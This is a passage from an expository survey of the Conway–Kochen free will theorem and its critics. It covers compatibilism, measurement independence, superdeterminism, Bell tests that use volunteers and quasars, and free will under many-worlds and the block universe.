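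Conway and Kochen reject compatibilism, which they think philosophers adopted only because physics was deterministic in Hume's day. They say the free will they mean is "active" and can affect the future, unlike the compatibilists' "passive" kind. Neither point is convincing. Lewis defended compatibilism in 1981, long after the discovery of quantum mechanics. He also thought that choices affect the future, since his hand would have gone up if he had chosen to raise it.

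### Semi-free particles

Strictly, the theorem places the undetermined event only near the measured particles, and not necessarily in them. The event might occur in other particles, which Conway and Kochen call "promptons", and these might determine how the measured particles respond. Conway and Kochen consider the distinction pedantic, but it matters for free will. A person with free will is herself the source of her choices, and an undetermined event near her does not make her the source.

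The freedom also belongs to the pair of particles rather than to either one. Suppose Alice measures the squared spin in the x, y and z directions, and Bob measures it in the z direction. Their results for z are either both 0 or both 1. Neither particle alone can have determined which, because Alice's result came first for some observers and Bob's came first for others. Conway and Kochen therefore locate the decision at both places together and call each particle only "semi-free", with "half a mind". They find it ironic that their proof of the particles' freedom depends on the link that limits it.

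Hermens (2010), in *Quantum Mechanics*, objects that experimenters have a different kind of freedom from particles, since the theorem assumes that experimenters' choices are independent of each other. He argues that when one particle responds, the other immediately loses its free will. This is slightly too strong, because although Alice's particle has to give 1, 1, 0 if Bob gets 0 for z, it can still give either 0, 1, 1 or 1, 0, 1 if he gets 1. The two kinds of freedom still differ, because nothing Bob does removes any of the 40 triples Alice can choose from.

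Conway and Kochen could answer that neither particle limits the other, because they decide together. But then the decision belongs to a pair of particles that may be on Earth and Mars, too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. It is hard to see what would make the pair a single agent, apart from the agreement between their outcomes.

Hermens adds that experimenters can decide not to measure anything. But a particle can't refuse to respond once an experimenter measures it. Conway and Kochen say much the same when they compare a particle's surroundings to a tribunal, which can force the particle to answer but can't dictate what the answer is.

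### Whether twinning separates freedom from chance

A common objection to libertarianism is that chance doesn't make a choice free. Conway and Kochen reply that the particles' behaviour is not mere chance, because "free behavior can be twinned, while random behavior cannot". Twinning is their word for the perfect agreement between the two particles. They admit they can't define either "free" or "random" operationally.

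Taken literally, the claim is false. Someone can toss a coin, write the result on two slips of paper, and send one to Earth and the other to Mars. Each slip reads "heads" half the time, and the two always match.

Conway and Kochen could reply that the slips only reveal a result that already existed, and that no slips written in advance could imitate the particles. Entangled particles do differ from slips of paper in this way, but that does not show that they are free rather than random, because a random process can also settle both outcomes together after Alice and Bob have chosen their settings. It does so in the model that Goldstein and colleagues used against the theorem's claims about randomness. Janus, the imaginary agent in Conway and Kochen's own consistency proof, produces twinned outcomes in the same way. Conway and Kochen write that he could use either "a truly random coin" or his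 own free will, and Alice and Bob could not tell which he had used.

Twinning is also a strange sign of freedom. If two students in separate rooms gave identical answers to every question in an exam, their teacher would suspect cheating rather than take this as evidence that they had answered freely. The theorem requires that the experimenters' choices *not* be twinned, since each must be able to choose any setting whatever the other does. The particles are therefore Conway and Kochen's only example of twinned free behaviour, and whether the particles' behaviour is free is the point in dispute.

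In 2022, Kochen accepted that randomness cannot establish free will, because tossing a coin to decide what to do does not make the decision free. He argued that correlations between particles matter instead. The spins of single electrons form a random sequence, he wrote, but two spin-1 atoms with a total spin of zero are "far from yielding random sequences". Yet each atom's results are random on their own. If Alice measures the squared spin in one direction on many such atoms, she gets 0 in a random third of cases, and so does Bob. The pattern appears only when they compare their results. The correlations may be evidence that nothing settled the outcomes beforehand, but they don't give either atom any control over its outcome.

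Kochen also speculates that if the brain is a quantum neural network, correlations of this kind might be the precursor of human free will. Even if they played a part in human decisions, the problem of control would remain.

### Human freedom as a premise

According to the theorem, particles are free if experimenters are. Allori objects that this assumes an answer to the philosophers' original question, which is whether experimenters are free. *The Free Will Function* (2012) also calls it circular to use free will to make room for free will, and notes that the theorem is equivalent to the claim that if particles have no free will, neither do experimenters. Someone who is sure that particles are not free could therefore use the theorem to argue that people aren't either.

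Conway and Kochen expected the charge of circularity, and they reply with a joke about a simpleton who watches an angler catch a bass with a minnow as bait, and protests that he saw the angler put the fish in. They likewise assume only a tiny amount of human free will, and deduce from it the freedom of particles all over the universe. This is a good answer to anyone who says that they get out only what they put in, but not to a sceptic about human free will, who doesn't grant even that tiny amount.

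Allori also thinks it is backwards to explain human freedom by the freedom of particles, since the theorem derives the particles' freedom from that of humans. This objection is weaker, because people can infer an explanation from what it explains, as when they infer fire from smoke. Conway and Kochen could likewise treat human freedom as evidence for the particles' freedom.

They could also point to versions of the theorem that don't mention human freedom. In 2006, Conway and Kochen proved the Free State Theorem, which covers theories that combine fixed laws with a starting state that can be anything. Given SPIN, TWIN and FIN, no such theory can exactly predict the outcomes for all the settings in the proof. This version relies on the variety of possible starting states instead of the experimenters' choices.

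Kochen gives another such version, in which a mechanical procedure replaces the experimenter's choice:

1. Suppose that a function gives the outcome for Bob's particle in each of the 33 directions.
2. A computer goes through the 40 perpendicular triples in a fixed order and displays the function's three values for each.
3. It stops at the first triple whose values are not two 1s and a 0. By the Kochen–Specker result, there must be one.
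4. The apparatus measures that triple and, by SPIN, gets two 1s and a 0. The function's prediction was therefore wrong.

Nobody makes a choice at any stage of the procedure, but it works only if the computer has the function, and determinism doesn't imply that anybody could ever work that function out. If nobody can, the proof still has to assume that the function covers measurements nobody makes.

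These versions also weaken the case for calling the particles free. Conway and Kochen used the word on the grounds that particles share a property with experimenters. If the theorem no longer involves the experimenters' freedom, there is no property for the particles to share.

Allori thinks what remains is either incoherent or uninteresting. If the particles' freedom is the kind libertarians have in mind, it belongs only to agents. Particles have mass and spin but no beliefs or desires, so attributing free will to them would be a category mistake. If it means only that their behaviour is undetermined within the limits TWIN sets, it is "constrained randomness". She compares such a particle to a puppet whose strings jerk at random within limits. Philosophers who think particles are agents will reject the first half of this argument, but the second half still applies to them, because the theorem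 gives no evidence of anything more than constrained randomness.

### Choosing and being undetermined

Hermens makes a similar point about the experimenters. Conway and Kochen define freedom negatively, as the absence of something that determines the choice. But choosing is an act, usually accompanied by a feeling of control, whereas an undetermined event can simply happen. He thinks people find the theorem's assumption about experimenters plausible because Alice and Bob can actually make choices, not because nothing determines what they choose. If a random process selected their settings, one could argue that the same process also selected the outcomes. That process would then need to produce outcomes only for the settings it selected, and the proof would fail.

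Hermens therefore recommends a different term, calling a particle's response "locally deterministic" if the past and the experimenter's actual choice together determine it, whichever choice she makes. In these terms, the theorem is that the responses of both particles can't be locally deterministic. This restatement keeps everything Conway and Kochen proved and leaves out the free will of particles.

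Being undetermined is at most one of several conditions for free will. Compatibilists don't think it is a condition at all, and libertarians always add others. Kane requires an effort to choose, and Balaguer requires a conscious decision made for reasons. In *Free will in the Free Will Theorem*, Van Dalen notes that philosophers often define free will as agency together with the ability to do otherwise, and argues that Conway and Kochen have not proved that particles have it in any philosophically meaningful sense. A particle's response could have been different, but a radium atom that decays by chance could also have decayed later, and nobody would normally conclude that the atom had the ability to do otherwise.

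In *Free Will and Quantum Mechanics* (2020), the physicist Stephen Boughn gives a qualified "yes" to the question of whether particles have free will, but he thinks the concept is badly defined and has little use outside law and religion. He also warns against treating freedom as unpredictability. People rely on being able to predict one another, and a shrewd judge of character might well predict which measurement an experimenter will choose. This objection does not quite apply to Conway and Kochen's definition, since one can often predict an undetermined choice. But it does suggest that people value something other than indeterminism when they value free choice.

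### Landsman's argument about Lewis

Klaas Landsman argues that the theorem needs only a compatibilist kind of freedom. He relies on the deterministic version of it that he published with Eric Cator. *Randomness?* (2019) writes x for the complete state of the world, A(x) for Alice's setting, B(x) for Bob's, and H(x) for the hidden state of the particles. The experimenters are free if, for every pair of settings a and b and every hidden state λ, there is a possible state of the world x with

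A(x) = a, B(x) = b and H(x) = λ.

So Alice is free in the sense that she could have chosen differently with the particles in the same state. Landsman (2016), in *On the notion of free will in the Free Will Theorem*, argues that this is essentially the freedom that Lewis described in his reply to the consequence argument. The two are similar because the tiny miracle that Lewis's account requires would happen just before her decision. The particles were already on their way by then, so their state would have been the same.

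Others also distinguish the experimenters' freedom from indeterminism. *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics* (2016) contrasts Conway and Kochen with John Bell, whom it describes as a compatibilist about the free choice of settings. Allori suggests it may be enough that the experimenters don't know what they will choose. This condition is too weak, because their choices could be correlated with the particles without anybody knowing.

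If Landsman is right, experimenters and particles need not have what Conway and Kochen call "exactly the same kind of freedom". The experimenters' choices have to be independent of the particles, which is possible even if the past determines those choices. The particles' responses are free only if the past does not determine them. Allori complains that Conway and Kochen use one word for two properties. This is unfair to their definition, which is the same for experimenters and particles, but their proof doesn't require the experimenters to be free in that sense.

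Landsman seems right to conclude that the theorem does not support libertarianism. His version neither assumes nor shows that anyone makes undetermined choices. Even if the particles' responses are undetermined, nothing follows about how people make choices, including choices about what to measure.

Landsman (2017) concludes in *Classical models of quantum mechanics* that the theorem challenges Lewis's compatibilism. On his reading, someone who accepts quantum mechanics and locality can't combine determinism with this kind of free choice.

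An example shows how this could cause trouble for Lewis. Suppose that the world is deterministic and that no outcome depends on the distant setting. Earlier events then give Bob's particle a value for each of the 33 directions, and on at least one triple those values can't satisfy SPIN. Suppose also that Alice measures a different triple and everything happens as quantum mechanics predicts. Lewis would say that she was able to measure a triple on which the values fail. But if she had, her outcomes would have violated SPIN, or else Bob could have violated TWIN by choosing a direction in which his outcome disagreed with hers.

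If SPIN and TWIN are laws, Alice was therefore able to do something that could have *caused* a law-breaking event in the laboratory. Lewis denied that people have this kind of power. He would have to say that she was unable to turn her magnet to that triple, even though she was awake, willing and standing next to it. If SPIN and TWIN are not laws, their success is a coincidence, because they hold only as long as nobody makes the wrong measurement.

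The difficulty is real, but it depends on experiments with entangled pairs, and Landsman himself calls it contrived for that reason. Lewis's followers can also avoid it by giving up locality, which was never part of his view. In Bohm's theory, Alice could have measured any triple, and her choice would have affected Bob's particle without breaking any law. They could also give up determinism, because Lewis argued only that people could act freely in a deterministic world, not that they live in one.

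## Whether experimenters' choices are independent of what they measure

The assumption that Alice and Bob have a "free choice" of settings can mean that nothing in the past determines which settings they choose. It can also mean measurement independence, the condition that their settings are not correlated with the hidden variables of the particles they measure.

A setting can be determined without being correlated with the particle it is used to measure, and it can be correlated without being determined. Settings from an old telephone directory, as in the earlier example, are determined but need not be correlated with the particles. Now suppose that an indeterministic device picks the experimenter's setting, and that a hidden property of the particle makes one setting 90% likely. The setting is then undetermined but strongly correlated with the particle.

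### Bell's free variables

John Bell at first confused these two assumptions. In 1976 he wrote that the settings in his argument were free variables, or at least not determined by the shared past of the two measurements. Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser criticised the argument, and Bell answered them the next year. *An Exchange on Local Beables* collects their papers. Bell wrote "I was mistaken" and conceded that his theorem does not follow if the settings are merely undetermined. The theorem requires that the settings "have implications only in their future light cones", so that they reveal nothing about earlier events, including the particles' hidden variables.

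Taken strictly, this would rule out every deterministic way of choosing a setting, because in a deterministic world each setting carries some information about the past. Bell therefore asked only for settings that are "effectively free for the purpose at hand". He imagined a deterministic random-number generator whose output depends on whether the millionth decimal digit of some input is odd or even. Someone who knows the output can tell whether that digit was odd, but this is very unlikely to be relevant to a photon. Shimony replied that exact independence still fails if the hidden variables include the complete state of the generator, since that state allows only one output. But he agreed that independence is reasonable if the hidden variables cover less, such as only the state of the particles, and he thought that he and Bell no longer disagreed.

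Walleczek (2016), in *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics*, contrasts Bell's view with that of Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner, who define a choice as free if it is correlated only with things it could have caused. No determined choice meets that definition, because it is correlated with its own causes. Bell's theorem requires only his relaxed condition, which allows determined choices.

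Cator and Landsman's mathematical version of the relaxed condition requires the hidden variable, Z, to be independent of the settings and, together with them, to determine the outcomes. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The complete state of the world would determine the outcomes, but it would also determine the settings, while a Z that never varied would be independent of the settings but contain no information about the particles. A deterministic world can meet both requirements if, for example, one group of facts about its beginning controls the experimenters and a separate, unrelated group controls the particles.

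### How little correlation is enough

Shimony, Horne and Clauser used a story to show what could go wrong without measurement independence. Someone writes a long list of settings and outcomes that agree with quantum mechanics. He sends the outcomes to the apparatus manufacturer, who programs the instruments to display them in order, whatever the settings. He sends the settings to the secretaries of the two physicists. Before each run, each secretary whispers the next setting to her physicist, who uses it. The physicists find a violation of Bell's inequality, although no influence has passed between their laboratories.

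In this story the list fixes every setting, but a much weaker correlation is enough. Suppose Alice sets her polariser at 0° or 45°, and Bob sets his at 22.5° or 67.5°. Each photon has a fixed response to each setting, regardless of how the distant polariser is set. Photon pairs come in four kinds, and the table shows whether the two photons respond the same way.

| Kind of pair | 0° and 22.5° | 45° and 22.5° | 45° and 67.5° | 0° and 67.5° |
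|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | differ | same | same | differ |
| 2 | same | differ | same | differ |
| 3 | same | same | differ | differ |
| 4 | same | same | same | same |
| Quantum probability that they differ | 14.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 85.4% |

Every pair that differs in the last column also differs in at least one of the first three. So if the mixture of kinds is the same for all settings, the first three percentages must add up to at least the fourth, but they add up to only 43.9%.

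The mixture can instead depend on the settings. In each column, one kind gives the result that is rare in quantum mechanics (kind 1 in the first column, kind 2 in the second, and so on). If that kind makes up 14.6% of the pairs measured at those settings, and each of the other three makes up 28.5%, the model gives all four quantum probabilities. No kind's share changes by more than 14 percentage points between settings. Michael Hall proved in 2010 that a dependence of 14%, in this sense, is enough to reproduce the correlations of two entangled electrons for every choice of measurement directions.

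Hall's result shows that Bell's theorem is sensitive to fairly small failures of independence, but it does not make such failures likely. Bell had considered whether hidden variables might make an experimenter's hand shake slightly as she reaches for the knob. He thought this would not matter, because the quantum predictions exceed the limit for local theories by a factor of up to √2. A shift of 14 percentage points is much more than a shaking hand would normally cause, and it has to follow exactly the right pattern.

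The free will theorem is harder to evade in this way. If the particles' hidden state fixes their outcomes, and neither outcome depends on the distant setting, then at least one of the 1,320 combinations of settings in the proof would violate SPIN or TWIN. According to quantum mechanics, such violations never happen, so that combination must never occur with that hidden state, rather than just occur less often than usual.

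### Superdeterministic theories

Superdeterminism is the view that measurement independence fails, and that a local, deterministic theory can therefore explain the quantum correlations. The word comes from Bell. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) quotes a 1990 passage where he used it for theories in which "there just are no free variables". He did not expect to see a serious theory of this kind, because he thought ordinary chaos in a complicated system such as a computer would make its outputs free enough, but he admitted he had no theorem to prove it.

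Hossenfelder and Palmer (2019), in *Rethinking Superdeterminism*, defend superdeterminism as a way to solve the measurement problem. They trace the problem to the linearity of the Schrödinger equation, which means that adding two of its solutions gives another solution. But the probabilities in a classical chaotic system also obey a linear equation, although the underlying motion is nonlinear, and they point out that the quantum equation has almost the same form. They infer that quantum mechanics is probably the statistical description of a deeper, nonlinear and deterministic theory. By Bell's theorem, such a theory must give up either locality or measurement independence, and they would rather keep locality because relativity seems to require it. The resemblance between the equations is suggestive, but it isn't enough to work out what the deeper theory is.

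They also argue that hidden variables need not be inside the particles. A newborn's blood type is a fact about the baby. In a deterministic world, the present also determines whether the baby will one day climb Mount Everest, but that information is spread over a large part of the world. If a particle's hidden variables are similarly spread out, they may include facts about the detector, which makes a correlation between the hidden variables and the detector less surprising.

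The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has developed a theory in which the world is a cellular automaton, a system of simple units that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Landsman (2020) explains in *Indeterminism and Undecidability* that the hidden state in this theory determines the measurement settings as well as the outcomes, whereas Bohm's theory normally takes the settings as given from outside. 't Hooft argues in *On the Free-Will Postulate in Quantum Mechanics* that the usual definition of free will cannot hold in a strictly deterministic theory. He proposes replacing it with the requirement of an "unconstrained initial state", which means that a theory should predict what would follow from any starting state. Changing a setting would then require changing something that came before it.

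This is close to the backtracking compatibilist's view that if a person had acted differently, the past would have been different too. 't Hooft is right that in a deterministic world a different setting requires a different past, but the particles need not have been different. If Alice had opened the telephone directory at a different page, something in her brain must have been different beforehand, but that difference need not have reached the photons. A superdeterminist has to explain why such a difference would always reach them.

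Palmer proposes an explanation in his invariant set theory, in which the possible states of the universe form a fractal, a set with gaps at every scale, within the space of all conceivable states. A state with the same particles but a different measurement setting may fall into a gap, which would make it impossible. Hossenfelder and Palmer compare this with Edward Lorenz's model of chaotic motion, whose state settles onto a fractal and never visits most of the states one can write down. But Waegell and McQueen argue that invariant set theory need not violate measurement independence. They understand independence as a claim about how often each hidden state actually occurs in randomly chosen samples, and those samples can still be representative even if some combinations of hidden state and setting never occur.

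Waegell and McQueen also describe a complete model by Ciepielewski, Okon and Sudarsky, published in 2023. Each point of space contains its own simulation of the entire universe, which follows Bohm's theory. The matter at each point in real space is whatever that point's simulation puts at the corresponding simulated point. Nothing travels between the points, so the model is local. The simulations agree only because they all began in the same state. The model proves that a local theory can reproduce the quantum predictions if it gives up measurement independence. It also shows that the required starting conditions can be simple to describe, although it needs infinitely many simulated universes to explain the real one.

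### Whether experiments could still teach anything

Shimony, Horne and Clauser thought it was a mistake to worry about correlations between settings and particles unless someone proposes a specific cause for them. In any experiment that relies on random selection, a sceptic can imagine that something in the distant past arranged the selection. Scientists who took this possibility seriously would have to dismiss the results of nearly all experiments. A trial of a new drug, for instance, would show nothing if the coin tosses that assign the patients always gave the drug to those who would have recovered anyway.

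Waegell and McQueen accept the connection with random sampling. On their account, measurement independence is the assumption that random samples are representative. For example, if half of a large number of apples are red and someone divides them at random between two boxes, about half of the apples in each box should be red. A poor sampling method can produce an unrepresentative sample. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million American voters, most of them wealthy, and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election, which he won by 62% to 37%. A better method would have corrected the mistake, but if superdeterminism is true, no method of sampling would give representative results in the experiments it concerns.

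Conway and Kochen defend their assumption of free will in the same way. They argue that induction "disappears if we are denied access to random samples", and that nature could then conspire to confirm false laws by preventing the experiments that would refute them. This is a good argument for measurement independence, but not for free will as they define it, which requires choices that the past leaves undetermined, because a deterministic shuffle can give a perfectly representative sample.

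Hossenfelder and Palmer reply that the objection relies on experience with classical physics, which may mislead us about quantum systems. *Aspects of Superdeterminism Made Intuitive* (2022) also disputes the charge that superdeterminism would make science impossible. Waegell and McQueen agree that it need not undermine the scientific method, but they think every superdeterministic theory involves a kind of conspiracy, and they call the idea "pre-scientific".

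The reply seems to work for drug trials, since independence could fail for the hidden variables of photons and still hold for patients. But Bell experiments are a harder problem for superdeterminists. Physicists have chosen settings with computer programs, quantum devices, distant stars and human volunteers. These methods have almost nothing in common, yet in the model with four kinds of pairs, the mixture would have to change in the same way whichever method was used. If superdeterminists explain this by a special initial state of the universe, that state must have led to each of these correlations. A law that forbids certain combinations could explain them all, so superdeterminists have good reason to look for one.

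Such a law would be more convincing if it predicted something new. Hossenfelder and Palmer hope for this, and propose repeating a measurement under conditions so similar that the hidden variables hardly change. If a deterministic theory is correct, the outcomes should agree more often than the Born rule predicts. Bell was open to a theory in which conspiracies of this kind are inevitable. He wrote that he would "not refuse to listen" when someone announced one, though he did not intend to look for one himself.

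Critics also object that superdeterminism takes away the experimenters' free will. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) reports Hossenfelder and Palmer's reply that free will may be compatible with determinism, depending on its definition. Waegell and McQueen argue that superdeterminism would restrict free will even on some prominent compatibilist accounts. By their account, most recent authors think instead that measurement independence has nothing to do with free will.

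Whether the experimenters choose freely may depend on how the correlation arises. The physicists who take their secretaries' advice do so willingly and could ignore it, so a compatibilist can say that they choose freely, although their choices are not independent of the outcomes. But if the laws never allow Alice to choose a certain setting when her particles are in a certain state, she lacks the ability she would normally have under Lewis's compatibilism, even if she never notices.

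### Settings from volunteers and quasars

The BIG Bell Test, held on 30 November 2016, was meant to make a correlation between settings and particles less plausible. About 100,000 volunteers played an online game in which they tried to enter unpredictable sequences of 0s and 1s. The organisers sent the resulting 97,347,490 digits to 12 laboratories on five continents, which used them to choose settings in 13 experiments on photons, single atoms, clouds of atoms and superconducting circuits. The results strongly contradicted theories that combine locality, measurement independence and fixed outcomes.

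People are bad at producing random sequences, but predictable settings don't invalidate the test if they are unrelated to the particles. The experiment excludes explanations in which hidden variables influence physical random-number generators but not people. It cannot exclude a common cause of the volunteers' choices and the particles' properties. The volunteers' choices also reached the laboratories over the internet, slowly enough that a signal could have carried information about them to the particles before measurement.

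Dominik Rauch and colleagues published the quasar experiment in 2018, using light far older than the Earth. Two telescopes on the island of La Palma collected light from quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. The colour of each quasar photon, redder or bluer than a chosen wavelength, set the polarisation measurement at one of two stations while the entangled photons were on their way. In one pair of quasars, the light had left one about 7.8 billion years ago and the other about 12.2 billion years ago. The team found a violation of Bell's inequality by 9.3 standard deviations.

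If an ordinary local cause correlated these settings with the entangled photons, it must have acted at least 7.8 billion years ago. That rules out 96% of the region of space and time since the Big Bang from which anything could have influenced the experiment. The team had to assume that nothing had changed the colour of the quasar light or selectively blocked some of it on its way, and that the entangled photons they detected were a fair sample.

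The remaining 4% includes the early universe, where a superdeterminist who appeals to special starting conditions would look for the cause. If the laws of physics forbid certain combinations of settings and particles, the age of the light makes no difference. Hossenfelder and Palmer therefore hold that no Bell test can decide whether measurement independence or outcome independence fails. But the experiment does make explanations that rely on a past cause much less attractive, because the cause would have had to act billions of years ago in a way that matched which quasar photons would later set which instruments on La Palma.

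A correlation might also come from something in the future. *Locality, Independence and the Pro-Liberty Bell* (1996) argues that Bell failed to distinguish between explaining the correlation by a common cause in the past and denying that it needs one. Someone who denies this can say that the choice of setting influences the particles' earlier state. Using light from ancient quasars to choose the settings can't rule that out either.

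### The Free State theorem

Conway and Kochen's Free State theorem assumes that the starting state can be anything, instead of assuming that experimenters have free will. They call theories that allow this free state theories, and regard them as the normal kind in physics since Descartes. They explain that the original proof uses free will only to ensure that the functions θₐ and θ_b give an outcome for every setting in the proof while all other relevant facts stay the same. In a free state theory, one can choose those facts as the starting conditions.

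This works if the starting state specifies the directions of the magnets and the state of the particles separately. A physicist can then combine any magnet directions with any particle state and calculate what the theory predicts.

Measurement independence is therefore part of the definition of a free state theory. Palmer's theory is not a free state theory, because it rules out some combinations of settings and particles. 't Hooft's case is less clear, since he also wants an unconstrained initial state. He could reply that the particles' hidden variables are not separate from the magnet's setting and do not stay the same when someone turns the magnet. Any starting state might then be possible, even if not every setting is possible for the same particles.

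Conway and Kochen recognise this way out. When they argue against random-collapse theories, they say their conclusion holds only "if we reject as fantastic" the idea that whatever controls the particles also completely controls the experimenters. They also accept that nobody can prove the assumption of free will. They compare determinism to solipsism, the belief that there is no external world, and consider both logically possible but not worth taking seriously. The comparison fits superdeterminism better than ordinary determinism, and it is too harsh on ordinary determinists because they can accept measurement independence.

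### Kochen's keypad

Kochen called his 2022 version "unconditional" because it doesn't rely on anyone's free will. It begins like the original proof, with functions θₐ and θ_b that give Alice's and Bob's outcomes with all other facts held fixed. TWIN and SPIN then require θ_b to give two 1s and a 0 on each of the 40 perpendicular triples, which is impossible. The new part is the mechanical search described earlier, in which Bob presses 40 numbered keys in order until the computer's screen shows a triple on which θ_b fails. The magnet then measures that triple.

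The search removes the need for undetermined choices, but the proof still needs the assumption that different settings can occur with the same hidden state.

The argument needs the assumption when it applies TWIN, which describes what happens when Alice and Bob make their measurements. Alice measures only one triple in any run, but Kochen applies TWIN to all 40 triples while holding the remaining facts fixed. That is valid only if Alice could have measured any of those triples with the particles in that state. A superdeterminist will say that if she had measured a different triple, the particles would have been in a different state, and a different function would have given their outcomes. The values of θ_b can then be wrong for some triple without causing a violation of SPIN or TWIN, as long as nobody measures that triple on particles in that state.

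The keypad doesn't rule out superdeterminism. The computer finds a triple on which the values for the particle's present hidden state fail, and the magnet measures that triple while the particle is still in that state. A superdeterminist says this combination can't occur, so he would have to predict that something always goes wrong, for example that the computer has the wrong function or that the magnet jams. That is hard to believe, but he already committed himself to it by denying that the setting could have been different with the same particles.

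Kochen's procedure shows that the assumption can be weak. It requires only that it be possible to measure the faulty triple on a particle in the state for which that triple is faulty. The settings don't have to be statistically independent of the hidden state, and here they depend on it completely, because the function on the screen determines where Bob stops. The procedure answers a determinist who accepts that any settings can occur with any hidden state and that distant settings make no difference. It gives a superdeterminist no new reason to accept the first claim, or a follower of Bohm any new reason to accept the second.

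## Free choice if the future already exists: many worlds and the block universe

Two pictures from physics seem to leave people with nothing to decide, because in both the future is already settled. In the many-worlds theory, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. In the block universe, the past, present and future are equally real.

### Why the free will theorem does not apply to many worlds

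The many-worlds theory is deterministic, and Bob's choice of setting does not affect what happens in Alice's laboratory. The free will theorem does not rule out this theory, because its proof assumes that each measurement has only one outcome. Conway and Kochen start from a measurement that "always yields one of the answers 0 or 1", and the functions in their proof give one answer for each setting.

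Suppose Alice measures the squared spin of her particle in directions x, y and z, and Bob measures its twin in direction z. In the many-worlds theory, the joint state then has three branches of equal weight. The weight of a branch is the number that the Born rule normally treats as a probability.

| Branch | Alice's outcomes for x, y, z | Bob's outcome for z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
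| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

SPIN and TWIN hold in every branch. The past determines that all three branches will exist, but Alice's measurement has no single outcome for the function θₐ to give. For the same reason, Bell's theorem does not apply, as Gisin (2010) acknowledges in *Are There Quantum Effects Coming from Outside Space-time?*

### Gisin's objections and Stoica's replies

Nicolas Gisin, who led some of the experiments on Bell's theorem, finds the consequences of this escape unacceptable. In *The Multiverse Pandemic*, a one-page polemic first published in French in 2010, Gisin (2022) objects that the many-worlds theory is deterministic, makes all the alternatives happen, and entangles everything with everything else, which leaves no room for creativity. The physicist Cristi Stoica answers all three objections. In *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, Stoica (2024) argues that the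 theory is compatible with both compatibilist and libertarian free will.

Gisin does not think determinism alone rules out free will. Newton never claimed that his physics was complete, so a free will outside physics could still push on matter, as Descartes thought it did through the pineal gland in the brain. Stoica replies that such a mind would have its own way of changing over time. Mind and matter together would form a larger system, and one could ask again whether its earlier states determine its later ones. This is a good reply, because moving the will outside physics does not explain how it makes choices.

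Stoica also suggests how a deterministic theory could include libertarian freedom. Some of the universe's initial conditions may have been left unsettled at the Big Bang, and people settle them when they choose. Alice's choice of coffee would then also settle microscopic details of the distant past that nobody had observed, and the Schrödinger equation would hold throughout. But if those conditions really are unsettled, the facts that exist before her choice do not determine it, and the world is not deterministic in the usual sense. If they are settled but unknown, her choice was determined all along. The proposal also doesn't explain how Alice controls which conditions her choice settles, or how it settles them. Stoica supposes that she acts as an uncaused cause, and says that no experiment could detect the difference.

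Gisin's second objection is that nobody really chooses if every option happens. Stoica points out that the theory does not make everything happen, only what can develop from the initial state. Suppose that Alice is deciding what to drink. Afterwards the state has the form

a × (Alice has coffee) + b × (Alice has tea),

where |a|² + |b|² = 1. Stoica says that if Alice wants coffee and not tea, b is zero. It is probably not exactly zero, because a quantum state can give a tiny weight to very unlikely events, such as a freak misfiring of her neurons. But if the branches with tea have a total weight of one in a trillion, her position is almost the same as in an ordinary deterministic world. She has coffee in nearly every branch, by weight, because she wanted it. A compatibilist can call that a free choice.

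A decision that depends on quantum chance is different. If Alice is torn and a quantum event in her brain tips the balance, both branches may have a weight of one half. Each contains an Alice who chose for reasons she accepts, and the two have exactly the same past. Within each branch, libertarians get the undetermined element they want, since nothing in Alice's past explains why this branch is the one with coffee. But she has not settled that she will have one drink and not the other, because both outcomes were certain to occur. Duplicates like the million in Goff's thought experiment, some of whom water the plant while the others don't, would then actually exist.

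The difference matters most when one of the options is wrong. If John is torn in this way about robbing the church poor box, he robs it in some branches and doesn't in others. He can't prevent the theft somewhere, but his character and reasoning affect the weights. If he had been more honest, the branches in which he steals would have had less weight.

Stoica argues that making both choices gives Alice more freedom, since she may want both drinks, though he concedes that each Alice enjoys only one. The argument is much less attractive in John's case, because someone trying hard not to steal gains nothing from having a successor who does. Stoica adds that things either exist or don't, so an alternative must be real somewhere for Alice to have it. He cites David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are as real as this one. But if Lewis was right, the alternatives exist whether or not the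 many-worlds theory is true. If he was wrong, it is unclear why an alternative has to happen anywhere, since a glass, for example, can be fragile even if no copy of it ever breaks.

The third objection is the weakest if it is about creativity in the ordinary sense. Leonardo worked on the *Mona Lisa* from 1503 to 1517, and Stoica sees no reason why that history would be less creative because other histories exist too. Each branch has as much entanglement as in standard quantum mechanics and is practically unaffected by the others. Gisin's deeper worry is that a will outside physics would have nowhere to act. He argued in 2010 that a push with the desired effect in one branch would have uncontrolled effects in most of the others. If the will also divided into branches, each part could act on its own branch, but the will would never make just one decision. This is a difficulty for anyone who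 shares Descartes's view of the will, but not for those who think choices are processes in the brain, since they do not need an outside push.

Gisin is more certain from experience that he is free than he is of any equation, so he concludes that the many-worlds theory must be false. But the theory predicts that in every branch there will be people who deliberate, decide and feel sure that they chose freely. Nobody experiences the other branches, so experience can't show that they don't exist.

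### The block universe

The block universe, which philosophers call eternalism, is the view that all times are equally real, much as all places are. Stoica's earlier paper *The post-determined block universe* (2019) finds hints of it in Augustine and Anselm, and traces its gradual appearance in physics to Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré, Albert Einstein and Hermann Minkowski.

The main argument for it comes from the relativity of simultaneity, and its best-known supporters in the 1960s were C. W. Rietdijk and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose Alice is standing still and Bob walks past her towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. If v is his speed, D the distance and c the speed of light, their ideas of what is happening "now" in Andromeda differ by

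vD/c².

At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, that is about four and a half days. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Somebody in Andromeda casts a vote at the moment that Bob counts as now. For Alice, the vote is still four and a half days in the future.
2. What is happening now is real, so the vote is real for Bob.
3. Bob is real for Alice, and what is real can't depend on who is walking. So the vote is real for Alice too, although it is in her future.
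4. For a voter at rest relative to Alice, events on Earth four and a half days after she and Bob meet are happening now. By the same reasoning, these are also real.

With other speeds and distances, the argument can reach any event in Alice's future.

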